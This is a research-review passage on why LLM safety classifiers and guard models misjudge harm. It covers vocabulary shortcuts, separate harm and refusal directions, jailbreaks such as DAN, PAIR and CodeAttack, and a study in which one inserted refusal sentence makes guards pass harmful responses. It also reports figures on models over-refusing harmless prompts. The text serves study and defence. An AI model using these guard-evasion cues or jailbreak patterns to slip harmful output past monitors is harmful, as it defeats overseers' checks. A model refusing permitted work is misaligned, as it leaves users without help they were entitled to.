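If the training data are to blame, better data should help. The obvious remedy is to pair each harmful example with a harmless one that shares its vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes a method of this kind, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains the probe on pairs of prompts that use the same words for different ends. The reasoning behind such training is simple for a linear probe. Its scores for the two prompts in a pair differ by

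$$w \cdot (h_{\text{harmful}} - h_{\text{harmless}}),$$

and whatever the two activation vectors have in common cancels out. If vocabulary contributes equally to both, a probe can't separate the pair by giving weight to vocabulary and has to use something else. In a preliminary pilot, the method did substantially better than standard probes on pairs with shared vocabulary. A pilot can't show whether the improvement would carry over to prompts from other sources.

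*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a model's own decision to refuse. It paired 150 harmful prompts with generated harmless ones that kept the sensitive words but asked for something like an explanation or a security audit. A seven-billion-parameter model with ordinary safety training refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished them. After training that included such pairs, a version of the same model still refused 98% of the harmful prompts but only 32.67% of the harmless ones. The test and training pairs were generated by the same procedure, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the style of those pairs. The results from before that training don't have this problem, and they are among the clearest evidence that vocabulary can drive refusal.

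A more thorough test comes from research on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that a detector could pass the standard test for these attacks without looking at the model. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the length of the texts were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. The researchers therefore added two kinds of harmless example to the training data: the same moment of the conversation without the attack, and the same moment with a harmless notice formatted like the attack.

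Standard probes on six open models had flagged a median of 80% of the attack-free moments and 98% of the harmless notices. Training on the new examples reduced these figures to 17% and 11%. Kale and Vishwanath also trained their own type of classifier on the old data, and it still flagged 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the data. The probes could already have read the more relevant signal from the activations, but the original training examples didn't require it.

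The new probes kept false alarms low, at 6% and 10%, in applications they had not seen during training. But when the attacker's request appeared as plain text, without the usual formatting, they caught only 58% of attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

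## The case that models represent harm apart from refusal

The second view of safety classifiers is that a language model's activations contain information about harm even when a probe fails to read it. On this view, the model represents a request as harmful at one point in its computation and determines whether to refuse at a later one, and a universal trigger disturbs the step in between. This would explain how a few words can change whether the model refuses hundreds of unrelated requests. Requests for malware and poison have little in common, but if both have to pass through the same step before the model refuses, a text that disturbs that step affects both.

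Suppose a model refuses whenever $g \cdot m(x)$ exceeds 0.5, where $m(x)$ is the strength of the harm signal for request $x$ and $g$ is how strongly that signal reaches the readout position. With $g = 1$, the model refuses requests with signals of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A trigger that lowers $g$ to 0.5 reduces $g \cdot m(x)$ to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, so the model answers all three requests, although $m(x)$ hasn't changed. A trigger that worked by supplying harmless-looking vocabulary would instead lower $m(x)$.

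If models represent harm apart from refusal, the harm signal should survive a trigger that removes the refusal. It should also persist when someone rewords a request without changing its purpose. And a detector that reads the signal directly should catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

### Two positions in the prompt

Much of the case rests on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025). They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens that normally follow the instruction are missing. If the refusal forms at those tokens, the last token of the instruction might hold something else. They therefore compared the activations at that token with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Both positions can draw on the entire instruction.

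Models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, so harm and refusal usually go together. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes. They computed one cluster of activations from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless ones that it accepted. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the harmful instructions that the model had accepted, and to the harmless ones that it had refused. One of their measures can be written as

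$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, each $\mu$ is the centre of a cluster, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A high score means that the instruction resembles the refused harmful ones.

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the other harmful ones, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model refused.

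The refused harmless instructions are stronger evidence than the accepted harmful ones. A model usually refuses a harmless instruction because it sounds alarming, so if the activations at the end of the instruction reflected only alarming words, these instructions should have fallen on the harmful side. The accepted harmful instructions may simply share wording with the refused harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues also examined neighbouring tokens and found that both groups fell on the expected side in every model only at the last token of the instruction. They acknowledge that their interpretation may be mistaken, because the activations at the end of the prompt might still encode a judgment of harm that is wrong in exactly the cases where the model behaves wrongly. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so they turned to interventions.

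### Steering harm and refusal apart

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had found theirs. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the two directions, so they are nearly perpendicular. This alone doesn't show that they represent different things, because a network could encode the same judgment differently at an ordinary word and at a template token.

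Adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, so ordinary steering also doesn't separate them. The researchers therefore designed a task in which harm and refusal call for opposite replies. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" typically signals refusal, but here it is the right answer for a harmless instruction.

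The model normally answered "No" for an instruction to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For an instruction to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

The cake example is weak evidence about the refusal direction because the model already answered "No", so the bomb example is a better test. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly", but the model answered "No". This suggests that the direction promotes the words of refusal whatever the question is. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse a plain instruction and answer "Certainly" when asked about harm. Both replies are appropriate to a harmful request,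 although one refuses and the other affirms.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly, by eliciting words that convey refusal. They expected that a model free to answer in its own words would sometimes decline and sometimes give a reply amounting to "No".

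### The harm signal when refusal is suppressed

Zhao and colleagues then looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The refusal score was negative overall for these prompts, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal. Both results fit the prediction that the signal survives, but they don't show what it consists of, because a detector of alarming words would also survive the fine-tuning.

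Activations at each token can't depend on later text, so adding a suffix doesn't change them at the request's last token. That part of the prediction therefore holds automatically. The real test is at the end of the user's whole message, after the suffix. A detector has to read the signal there because the boundary between the request and the suffix isn't marked.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, though only at some depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. At layer 27, each direction from the prompt lined up with its counterpart from the response, while harmfulness and refusal stayed nearly perpendicular. This makes it less likely that the two directions differ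 only because they come from different token positions.

Their jailbreak results are less favourable to the view. Each of the three attacks they tested left a different pattern in the prompt's activations at layer 27.

| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

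Only DAN fits the two-step account. PAIR rewords a request but keeps its aim, and the harm signal went negative, contrary to the prediction that it should persist when the words change. The refusal signal was active under PAIR, yet the model complied, which is also a problem for the idea that refusal depends on this one direction. Chua and colleagues left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them, so this evidence doesn't show what a suffix does to the harm signal.

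The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. For the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, activations during the response resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. For CodeAttack, they lay in a separate region with weaker signals. This suggests that a model can represent the harm in its answer even when it didn't represent the request as harmful. Harm is easier to detect in the answer because a request disguised as code may produce an openly dangerous one.

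If attacks exploit a gap between harm and refusal, closing the gap should stop them. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmful prompts would activate the harm and refusal directions together. The average success rate of four jailbreak attacks fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and over-refusal also fell. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, so the coupling may not account for all of the improvement.

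### Detectors that read the signal

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm signal into a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster its activations fall into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of the guard model from Inan and colleagues, on prompts that had jailbroken the models with adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They report that Latent Guard did as well or better on all three types. The widest gap they highlight is on persuasion prompts for Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 3 classified 17.8% correctly. The models had complied with all of these prompts, so each one Latent Guard classified correctly is a case where the activations indicated harm but the model did not refuse.

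Persuasion prompts reword a request, so the 75% figure supports the prediction that the signal holds under rewording. The PAIR result is evidence against it. The studies used different models, attacks and ways of measuring the signal, any of which might explain the conflict. A more direct test would apply the harmfulness direction to the requests from which Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording.

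In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues call the difference between what a model registers and what it does a "recognition–enforcement gap". They trained small probes on each layer and combined several layers into one detector. On four test sets, the detector for Qwen2.5-7B averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with 64.7% when the same model judged the prompts in words. Both verdicts come from the same network, so the comparison fairly tests whether activations give better detection than output.

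One of the four test sets is an exception to the average. The harmful training prompts all described sexual or otherwise explicit images, and three of the test sets also targeted the kind of content that image filters block. On the fourth, which mixed tweets, harmful instructions and synthetic text, the detector had higher accuracy than the model's own judgment (83.7% against 74.3%) but a lower AUROC (0.751 against 0.855). The model's output was therefore better at ranking unfamiliar kinds of harm than the detector, which used the model's activations.

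Liu and colleagues' probes could distinguish harmful and harmless prompts from the first layer onward. Like the first-layer probes of Wang and colleagues, this suggests that the words in the prompts contribute a good deal. To reduce this effect, Liu and colleagues matched their harmless training prompts to the harmful ones in structure. In Qwen3-4B, probes on the early layers still detected a harmful prompt when a fictional framing was placed in front of it, but probes on the last layers mostly missed it. This is what we would expect if models represent harm apart from refusal and later processing overrides the signal, although Liu and colleagues do not claim that the model uses the features their probes read.

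### How the signal develops across layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the signal through the whole network. At each layer $\ell$ they computed a harm direction

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{safe}}\right),$$

where $S_\ell$ describes how much prompts with the same label differ among themselves. The formula starts from the difference of means and gives less weight to variation that has nothing to do with the label. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the activations at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts started near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rose steadily through the middle ones and ended above about 0.4. Harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated.

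Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a new direction at every layer, so the rising curve shows that the classes become easier to separate with depth, but not necessarily that a single signal grows stronger. They also offer a formal proposition that the curve must rise, but one of its assumptions is that the projection of harmful prompts increases with depth, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

Their detector, HERALD, summarises each curve in seven numbers, such as its final value, how consistently it rises and the layer at which it first passes a threshold. A network with 288 parameters then classifies the input from these numbers. They compared HERALD with four guard models, which they don't name, on eight benchmarks. The scores are F1 values, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, averaged over the two classes and multiplied by 100.

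| Detector | Average F1, eight benchmarks | F1 on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 89.3 | 98.4 |
| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 95.8 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 84.7 | 92.1 |
| Guard A | 78.0 | 66.1 |
| Guard B | 71.4 | 58.3 |
| Guard C | 84.4 | 96.9 |
| Guard D | 87.8 | 96.4 |

Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beats every guard on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, whichever model it runs on. In their results, it does so only on OLMo2-7B, which is also the only model on which its average is better than Guard D's. HERALD is still impressive given that it stores only about 262 kilobytes of directions.

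The control experiments weaken the link between HERALD's performance and harm. When the researchers replaced the harm directions with random ones, HERALD still scored between 76.9 and 79.9, about level with Guard A and well above Guard B, so much of its performance doesn't depend on finding a harm direction. The shape of the curve also adds little, because on OLMo2-7B the final value alone scored 87.8, only 1.5 points below the full detector. The detector also reached 80.4 using just the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where the harm signal is supposedly still mostly near zero.

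Mohammad and Bayazıt appended harmless text to jailbreak prompts. Fifty tokens lowered the F1 on Llama-3.1-8B from 86.3 to 85.0, and 200 tokens lowered it to 81.5. A version that used the highest value from any layer fell only from 85.9 to 83.8. This suggests the signal mostly survives ordinary padding, but they had not optimised the text to defeat it.

### Features inside a guard model

The same separation might exist inside a guard model, whose only job is to give the verdict. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, looked for it in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Fomin used to break activations down into features. They took the highest activation of each feature $j$ in each safe or unsafe sample, and scored the feature by

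$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over the samples. A feature that averages 3 on unsafe samples and 1 on safe ones scores 2 if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 0.5 if they are 2. The researchers typically kept the 32 best features. As the text came in, they added up the features' activations at each token, weighted by these scores, and flagged the text once the sum crossed a threshold.

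On average, the features classified text better than the guard they came from. Average F1 for the unsafe class rose from 84.4 to 90.8 on three sets of prompts and from 77.7 to 84.3 on three sets of responses. The whole gain on responses came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where F1 rose from 63.2 to 88.8. The features scored 3.6 points lower than the guard on BeaverTails and 2.2 points lower on Aegis2.0.

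Fang and colleagues conclude that guard models represent more information about risk than their verdicts show. The uneven gains could have a simpler explanation. The line between safe and unsafe differs across datasets, and all three sizes of Qwen3Guard scored about 63 on SafeRLHF, which may mean that the dataset's labels don't match the guard's policy. The researchers used labelled samples from public safety benchmarks to choose the features and could set the threshold themselves, so their detector may fit the benchmarks' labels better without containing more information about harm.

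The method also worked on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model without guard training. Features from its middle and late layers gave an F1 of 80 to 85 on three datasets, so the guard's training can't be the only source of the information. For comparison, a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of about 67 on a dataset that is half unsafe. Features from layer 9 scored about 20 points lower than those from layer 18, a much larger difference than HERALD showed between early and late layers. This larger difference fits better with features that represent something more abstract than vocabulary.

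It is still unclear whether these features respond to words. Fang and colleagues used each feature's highest activation because, they write, specific keywords or short phrases often trigger safety risks. That choice suits a keyword detector. But when human annotators marked where the unsafe content began in 300 responses, the feature-based detector tended to intervene near that point. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard often intervened earlier, which the researchers think is because it overreacts to individual words.

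### What steering can establish

Steering along the harmfulness direction can change a model's behaviour, but as with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, this doesn't show that the direction represents only harm. A vector that encoded "this is illegal", "this topic is sensitive" or "people who ask this usually have bad intentions" could also make a model refuse a request for a cake recipe and answer that the recipe might cause harm.

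The low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions is only weak evidence that models represent the two separately. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) showed that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers can mix them. Evidence that harm and refusal are separate has to come from the effects of the interventions.

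Zhao and colleagues' control, a question about harm appended to each instruction, rules out two simpler explanations. If the harmfulness direction only promoted words of refusal, the model would have answered "No" to the question. If it only promoted agreement, it would not have made the model refuse plain instructions. Its effect depends on what the model has been asked, as one would expect of information that feeds into a decision. The refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" for both the cake and the bomb, so not every vector that causes refusal behaves this way.

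These controls separate harm from refusal, but not from features that often accompany harm, such as topic and wording. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. The model might therefore have several representations tied to topics such as drugs or violence, with no general concept of harm. The directions of Chua and colleagues may also reflect differences between datasets, because all 300 harmful prompts came from AdvBench and all 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. Later work found that the instruction's last token can by itself explain the harmfulness direction. Steering with directions built from pairs of requests that share their topic, vocabulary and final word, and differ only in whether they are harmful, would remove most of these alternative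 explanations.

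## The case that classifiers learn meaningful but misleading cues

A classifier could also learn to recognise something meaningful other than harm. Suppose a guard model has learned to detect refusals. Refusing is part of what a response means, and in ordinary data, responses that refuse usually contain nothing dangerous. But an assistant can refuse in one sentence and give dangerous instructions in the next, and a guard that treats any refusal as a sign of safety would let those instructions through.

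On this third view, a universal trigger works by adding a meaning that the classifier associates with "safe", while the rest of the text stays as harmful as before. The classifier may interpret the added text correctly and still be wrong to base its label on that meaning.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

The idea comes from research on images. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes often exploit real patterns in the data that predict the right answer but that people can't see. Researchers had previously tended to attribute such errors to flaws in the networks or accidents of limited training data.

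They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho,$$

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change an attacker could make:

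$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and $\gamma > 0$. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier learns robust and non-robust features alike.

To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each training photo slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the photo as that class. In one version, every photo from the same class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". To a person, this training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new classifier trained on it got 43.7% of ordinary photos right, when guessing would give 10%. If it had learned from the visible dogs, it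 would have labelled real dogs as cats and scored close to zero. It must therefore have learned from the invisible alterations, and the same patterns must occur in real photos of cats. With randomly chosen wrong labels, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention some that another researcher built without using any such feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead proposes that adversarial examples arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features therefore overlap, and an attacker can change one by changing unrelated ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether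 non-robust features are really useful, since useful features should also be enough for learning good representations.

These explanations make different predictions about triggers. If a trigger exploits a pattern in the training data, a researcher should be able to find that pattern by counting labels, before testing any classifier. Blind spots and overlapping features would not show up in such a count.

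### Refusals in the training data

*When Refusal Looks Safe*, an August 2026 study by researchers from Alibaba and three universities, starts with a count of this kind. The researchers audited only the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, which contains WildGuard's training data, and GR-Train, the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

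| Response | Harm label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance | Unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |

A rule that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be correct for 89% of these responses in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues show how fragile this rule is. Let $f$ be $+1$ for a refusal and $-1$ otherwise, and let $y$ be $+1$ for unharmful responses. Almost exactly half of the WildGuardMix responses are refusals, so $f$ already has an average near 0 and a variance near 1. Its usefulness is $(10{,}651 + 8{,}341 - 2{,}294)/21{,}286$, or about 0.78. If an attacker can add a refusal sentence to any response, every harmful response can have $f = +1$, and the figure falls to $(10{,}651 - 8{,}341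 - 2{,}294)/21{,}286$, which is less than 0.001. The feature is very useful but almost completely non-robust, even though anyone can see it, unlike the patterns in the photos.

The imbalance results from how the researchers built the data. According to *WildGuard*, they sent each prompt to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. They then had GPT-4 label the responses, with instructions to judge harmfulness only for responses that did not refuse. WildGuard's output format may strengthen the link between the two labels, because the model generates the refusal label just before the harm label, so the second can depend on the first.

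The zero in the table is a count of refusal labels. Some of the 8,341 harmful responses may still contain a refusal sentence, because the *WildGuard* annotation guidelines treat "refusal then compliance" as a form of compliance. The researchers also added compliant responses with warnings and caveats to make refusals harder to confuse with compliance. But most of these answer harmless questions, so they can't teach a guard that a harmful response may contain a refusal. Counting refusal sentences in the harmful responses would measure the association more directly.

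### One added sentence

The researchers then tested nine guards from six families. They took every response labelled "harmful" in two test sets, 282 in WildGuardTest and 394 in Aegis2 Test, and inserted a refusal cue between sentences or at the start or end, changing nothing else. The three cues were based on the most common refusals in WildGuardMix: a plain statement that the assistant can't fulfil the request, the same statement preceded by an apology, and a friendly greeting followed by a refusal. Three control sentences contained no refusal. One introduced the requested information, another mentioned that the topic involved safety considerations, and the last named the capital of France.

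For cues at position $s$, the detection failure rate is

$$\mathrm{DFR@3}(s) = \frac{1}{|D_H|} \sum_{x \in D_H} \max_{p \in P_3} I^{\,p,s}(x),$$

where $D_H$ is the set of harmful responses and $P_3$ the set of three cues. $I^{\,p,s}(x)$ is 1 if the guard calls the original response harmful and the version with cue $p$ unharmful, and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that a response counts once if any of the three cues flips it.

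On Aegis2 Test, for example, WildGuard caught 334 of the 394 harmful responses. With the cues at the end, at least one of the three flipped 234 of those verdicts, a failure rate of 234/394, or 59.4%. If an attacker could try all three cues, the guard would catch only 100 responses, and its recall would fall from 85% to 25%. Only responses that the guard had caught can flip, so a guard with poor recall can also have a low failure rate.

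The researchers report the controls for sentences at the start of WildGuardTest responses:

| Guard | Failure rate, refusal cues | Failure rate, control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
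| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The three guards trained on the audited datasets have the widest gaps between cues and controls, apart from the small Llama Guard 3. The two Nemotron guards at the bottom, trained on data from another dataset, Aegis2, have almost no gap. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the gap is only about two points, which is weak evidence that refusals in particular affect them. Llama Guard 3 8B failed much more often, 23.86% of the time, when the cues were at the end of Aegis2 Test responses. There were no controls at that position, so it isn't clear how much of this comes from the refusal and how much from adding any sentence there.

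One refusal sentence affected WildGuard far more than Tasawong and colleagues' lists of safe-sounding words, which lowered its recall on harmful prompts by about two percentage points. The tasks differ, since the lists were tested on prompts and the refusal sentence on responses, but the refusal sentence also adds much less text.

General-purpose language models show a similar weakness. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 of them pairs of responses that differed only in an apologetic refusal at the start of one, and asked which was safer or whether they tied. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points, Command R favoured the other version by 49 points, and Command R Plus judged nearly all the pairs to be ties. A model comparing two otherwise identical texts may use the apology as a tie-breaker, which is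 a milder mistake than calling harmful text harmless. In a more realistic test, where the paired responses came from different models, adding the apology changed a model's win rate by at most 15 points.

### A refusal or the words of a refusal

The cues might work only because they contain words that go with the label "unharmful", in which case the keyword account would explain the shortcut without assuming that guards recognise refusals. To test this, the researchers built up two of the cues piece by piece. WildGuard's failure rate was 4.63% with the first two words of the plain refusal, 9.96% with the first three and 21.35% with the whole sentence. For the apologetic version, the rate was 7.12% with the apology alone, 16.01% once the refusal had begun and 37.72% with the complete sentence. The last three words of each cue, which don't express a refusal by themselves, flipped no verdicts.

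A keyword counter such as naive Bayes gives each word a fixed effect on the score. Those last three words flipped nothing on their own, but adding them to the two-word opening of the plain refusal more than quadrupled the failure rate. This is easier to explain if WildGuard combines the words into a refusal and responds more strongly to more complete refusals.

This result doesn't rule out a keyword counter, because a failure rate measures how many responses cross the threshold, not how far their scores move. If every caught response were some distance from the threshold, a small shift might flip none of them, but the same shift could flip many once other words had moved the responses closer. Measuring WildGuard's score after each added piece would show whether the pieces' effects simply add up.

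A complete stock sentence also matches the training data better than half of one, so WildGuard may have memorised common phrases instead of learning what they mean. Three differently worded refusals also flipped its verdicts, but the rates ranged from about 7% to 38%. A harder test would use a refusal with none of the usual words, and a sentence that quotes a refusal without refusing anything.

WildGuard's results suggest that the different cues all push a single signal, but by different amounts. Its failure rate for the three main cues together is 37.72%, exactly the rate for the apologetic cue alone, so the apologetic cue flipped every verdict that the other two flipped. Trying six cues raised the rate only to 38.08%. GuardReasoner 1B doesn't follow this pattern. Its rate was 13.17% for the apologetic cue, 21.71% for three cues and 28.11% for six, so different cues flipped different responses.

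### Harm verdicts and refusal verdicts

Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. If they detect the cue as a refusal, adding it should change that label too. The researchers counted both kinds of change for each harmful response with each cue at its start.

Out of 1,000 such combinations, WildGuard's harm verdict would flip to "unharmful" in about 265, and its refusal verdict would flip from "compliance" to "refusal" in about 333. Both would flip in about 163. If the two were independent, we would expect only about 88, so they are clearly connected. But only the harm verdict would flip in about 102 cases, and only the refusal verdict in about 170. The connection was looser in Qwen3Guard 8B, where only 18.6% of harm flips came with a refusal flip.

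This rules out the simplest explanation of WildGuard's failures, that it first outputs "refusal" and then bases its "unharmful" verdict on that output. The two verdicts could still depend on the same internal refusal signal, with a different threshold for each. Testing whether they do requires changing the network itself.

### Removing the shortcut from a guard

The researchers adapted a method from Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, who had used it to find the parts of chat models responsible for refusals and for planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. The method, sparse complementary masking, leaves the guard's weights as they are and attaches a gate to every attention head and every MLP neuron. The gate multiplies that component's contribution to the residual stream by 1 or 0. For the attention heads in layer $\ell$, the output becomes

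$$\mathrm{MHA}^{M}_\ell = \sum_h m_{\ell,h}\, a_{\ell,h},$$

where $a_{\ell,h}$ is what head $h$ would normally add and $m_{\ell,h}$ is its gate. The neurons have an analogous sum.

Training adjusts numbers in small steps, but a gate can only be open or closed. Each gate therefore has an underlying number $t$ and is open when $\sigma(t)$ is above 0.5. To work out which way to adjust $t$, the method treats the gate as if its value were $\sigma(t)$, which changes smoothly. A gate with $t = 0.3$ has $\sigma(t) = 0.57$ and is open. If training lowers $t$ to $-0.2$, then $\sigma(t) = 0.45$ and the gate closes.

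The gates divide the guard into two branches. The retained branch uses the components with open gates. The complementary branch reverses every gate, so it uses only the components that the retained branch leaves out. For most guards, the researchers collected 300 pairs of a harmful response and a cue that had flipped the verdict, and trained the complementary branch to reproduce those mistakes. They trained the retained branch to match the original guard's output on 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals and half compliant responses. The loss is

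$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\mathrm{corr}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{corr}}(M) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sc}}(1-M) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{corr}}$ is small when the retained branch gives the right outputs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sc}}$ is small when the complementary branch makes the mistakes. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sparse}}$ penalises a large complementary branch. Training minimises the sum of these terms, with weights of 10, 1 and 10, to find a small set of components that can produce the error on their own while the rest still behave like the original guard.

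Finally, the researchers permanently set the weights of the complementary components to zero, which adds no computation when the guard runs. The share of components removed ranged from 0.7% in Qwen3Guard 8B to 8.6% in WildGuard.

They applied the method to seven guards, leaving out the two Nemotron models because the cues hardly affected them. The average failure rate for cues at the start of WildGuardTest responses fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's fell from 37.72% to 2.85%. The training used cues only at the start, but the average rate for cues at the end also fell, from 12.17% to 2.82%, so the same components seem to matter wherever the refusal appears. On BeaverTails, which was not used in training, the average rate for cues at the start fell from 17.00% to 4.00%.

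The guards could still recognise real refusals. Across the five guards that report refusals, the average F1 for refusals fell from 87.06 to 86.58, and no guard's score changed by more than 2.11 points. The share of harmful responses that at least one cue caused to be misclassified as refusals fell from 25.27% to 7.66%.

The mask had to include both attention heads and neurons. When the researchers masked only attention heads in WildGuard, the failure rate stayed at 16.01%. When they masked only neurons, it fell to zero, but the guard then caught just 30% of unmodified harmful responses, less than half as many as before masking. The neuron-only mask had evidently removed neurons that WildGuard needs to judge harm.

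### What the masking separates

The researchers conclude that the guard's reliance on the shortcut is partly separable from its ability to recognise genuine refusals. Much of the cue's effect on the verdict passes through a small part of the network, and the guard can still identify genuine refusals without that part. This evidence is stronger than a probe's accuracy because it comes from an intervention.

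But a genuine refusal, unlike a harmful response with a refusal sentence in it, usually declines throughout and contains no instructions, so a guard can recognise it in several ways. Masking may have stopped guards from reacting to a single refusal sentence but left them able to judge whether the response as a whole refuses. This would also explain why the cues stopped flipping both verdicts. If so, the method separates two ways of detecting refusal, and provides weaker evidence about whether guards represent refusal and harm separately.

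Masking may also have made some guards stricter overall. In the guards that answer without reasoning first, the complementary branch had to give the same harm verdict, "unharmful", for every cue example. Components that favour "unharmful" whether or not there is a refusal could meet that requirement, and removing them would make the guard more likely to flag any response. The results for Llama Guard 3 8B are consistent with this. After masking, its recall on unmodified WildGuardTest responses rose from 62.41% to 77.30%, while its precision, calculated from the reported F1 and recall, fell from about 83% to 71%. Refusal cues then flipped 0.35% of harmful responses, fewer than the 4.26% that control sentences had flipped before masking.

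Greater strictness can't explain all the results. Qwen3Guard 0.6B's recall on the same test fell by 3.2 points, yet its failure rate also fell, from 8.87% to 0.35%. Comparing each masked guard with the original at a lower threshold would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the shortcut.

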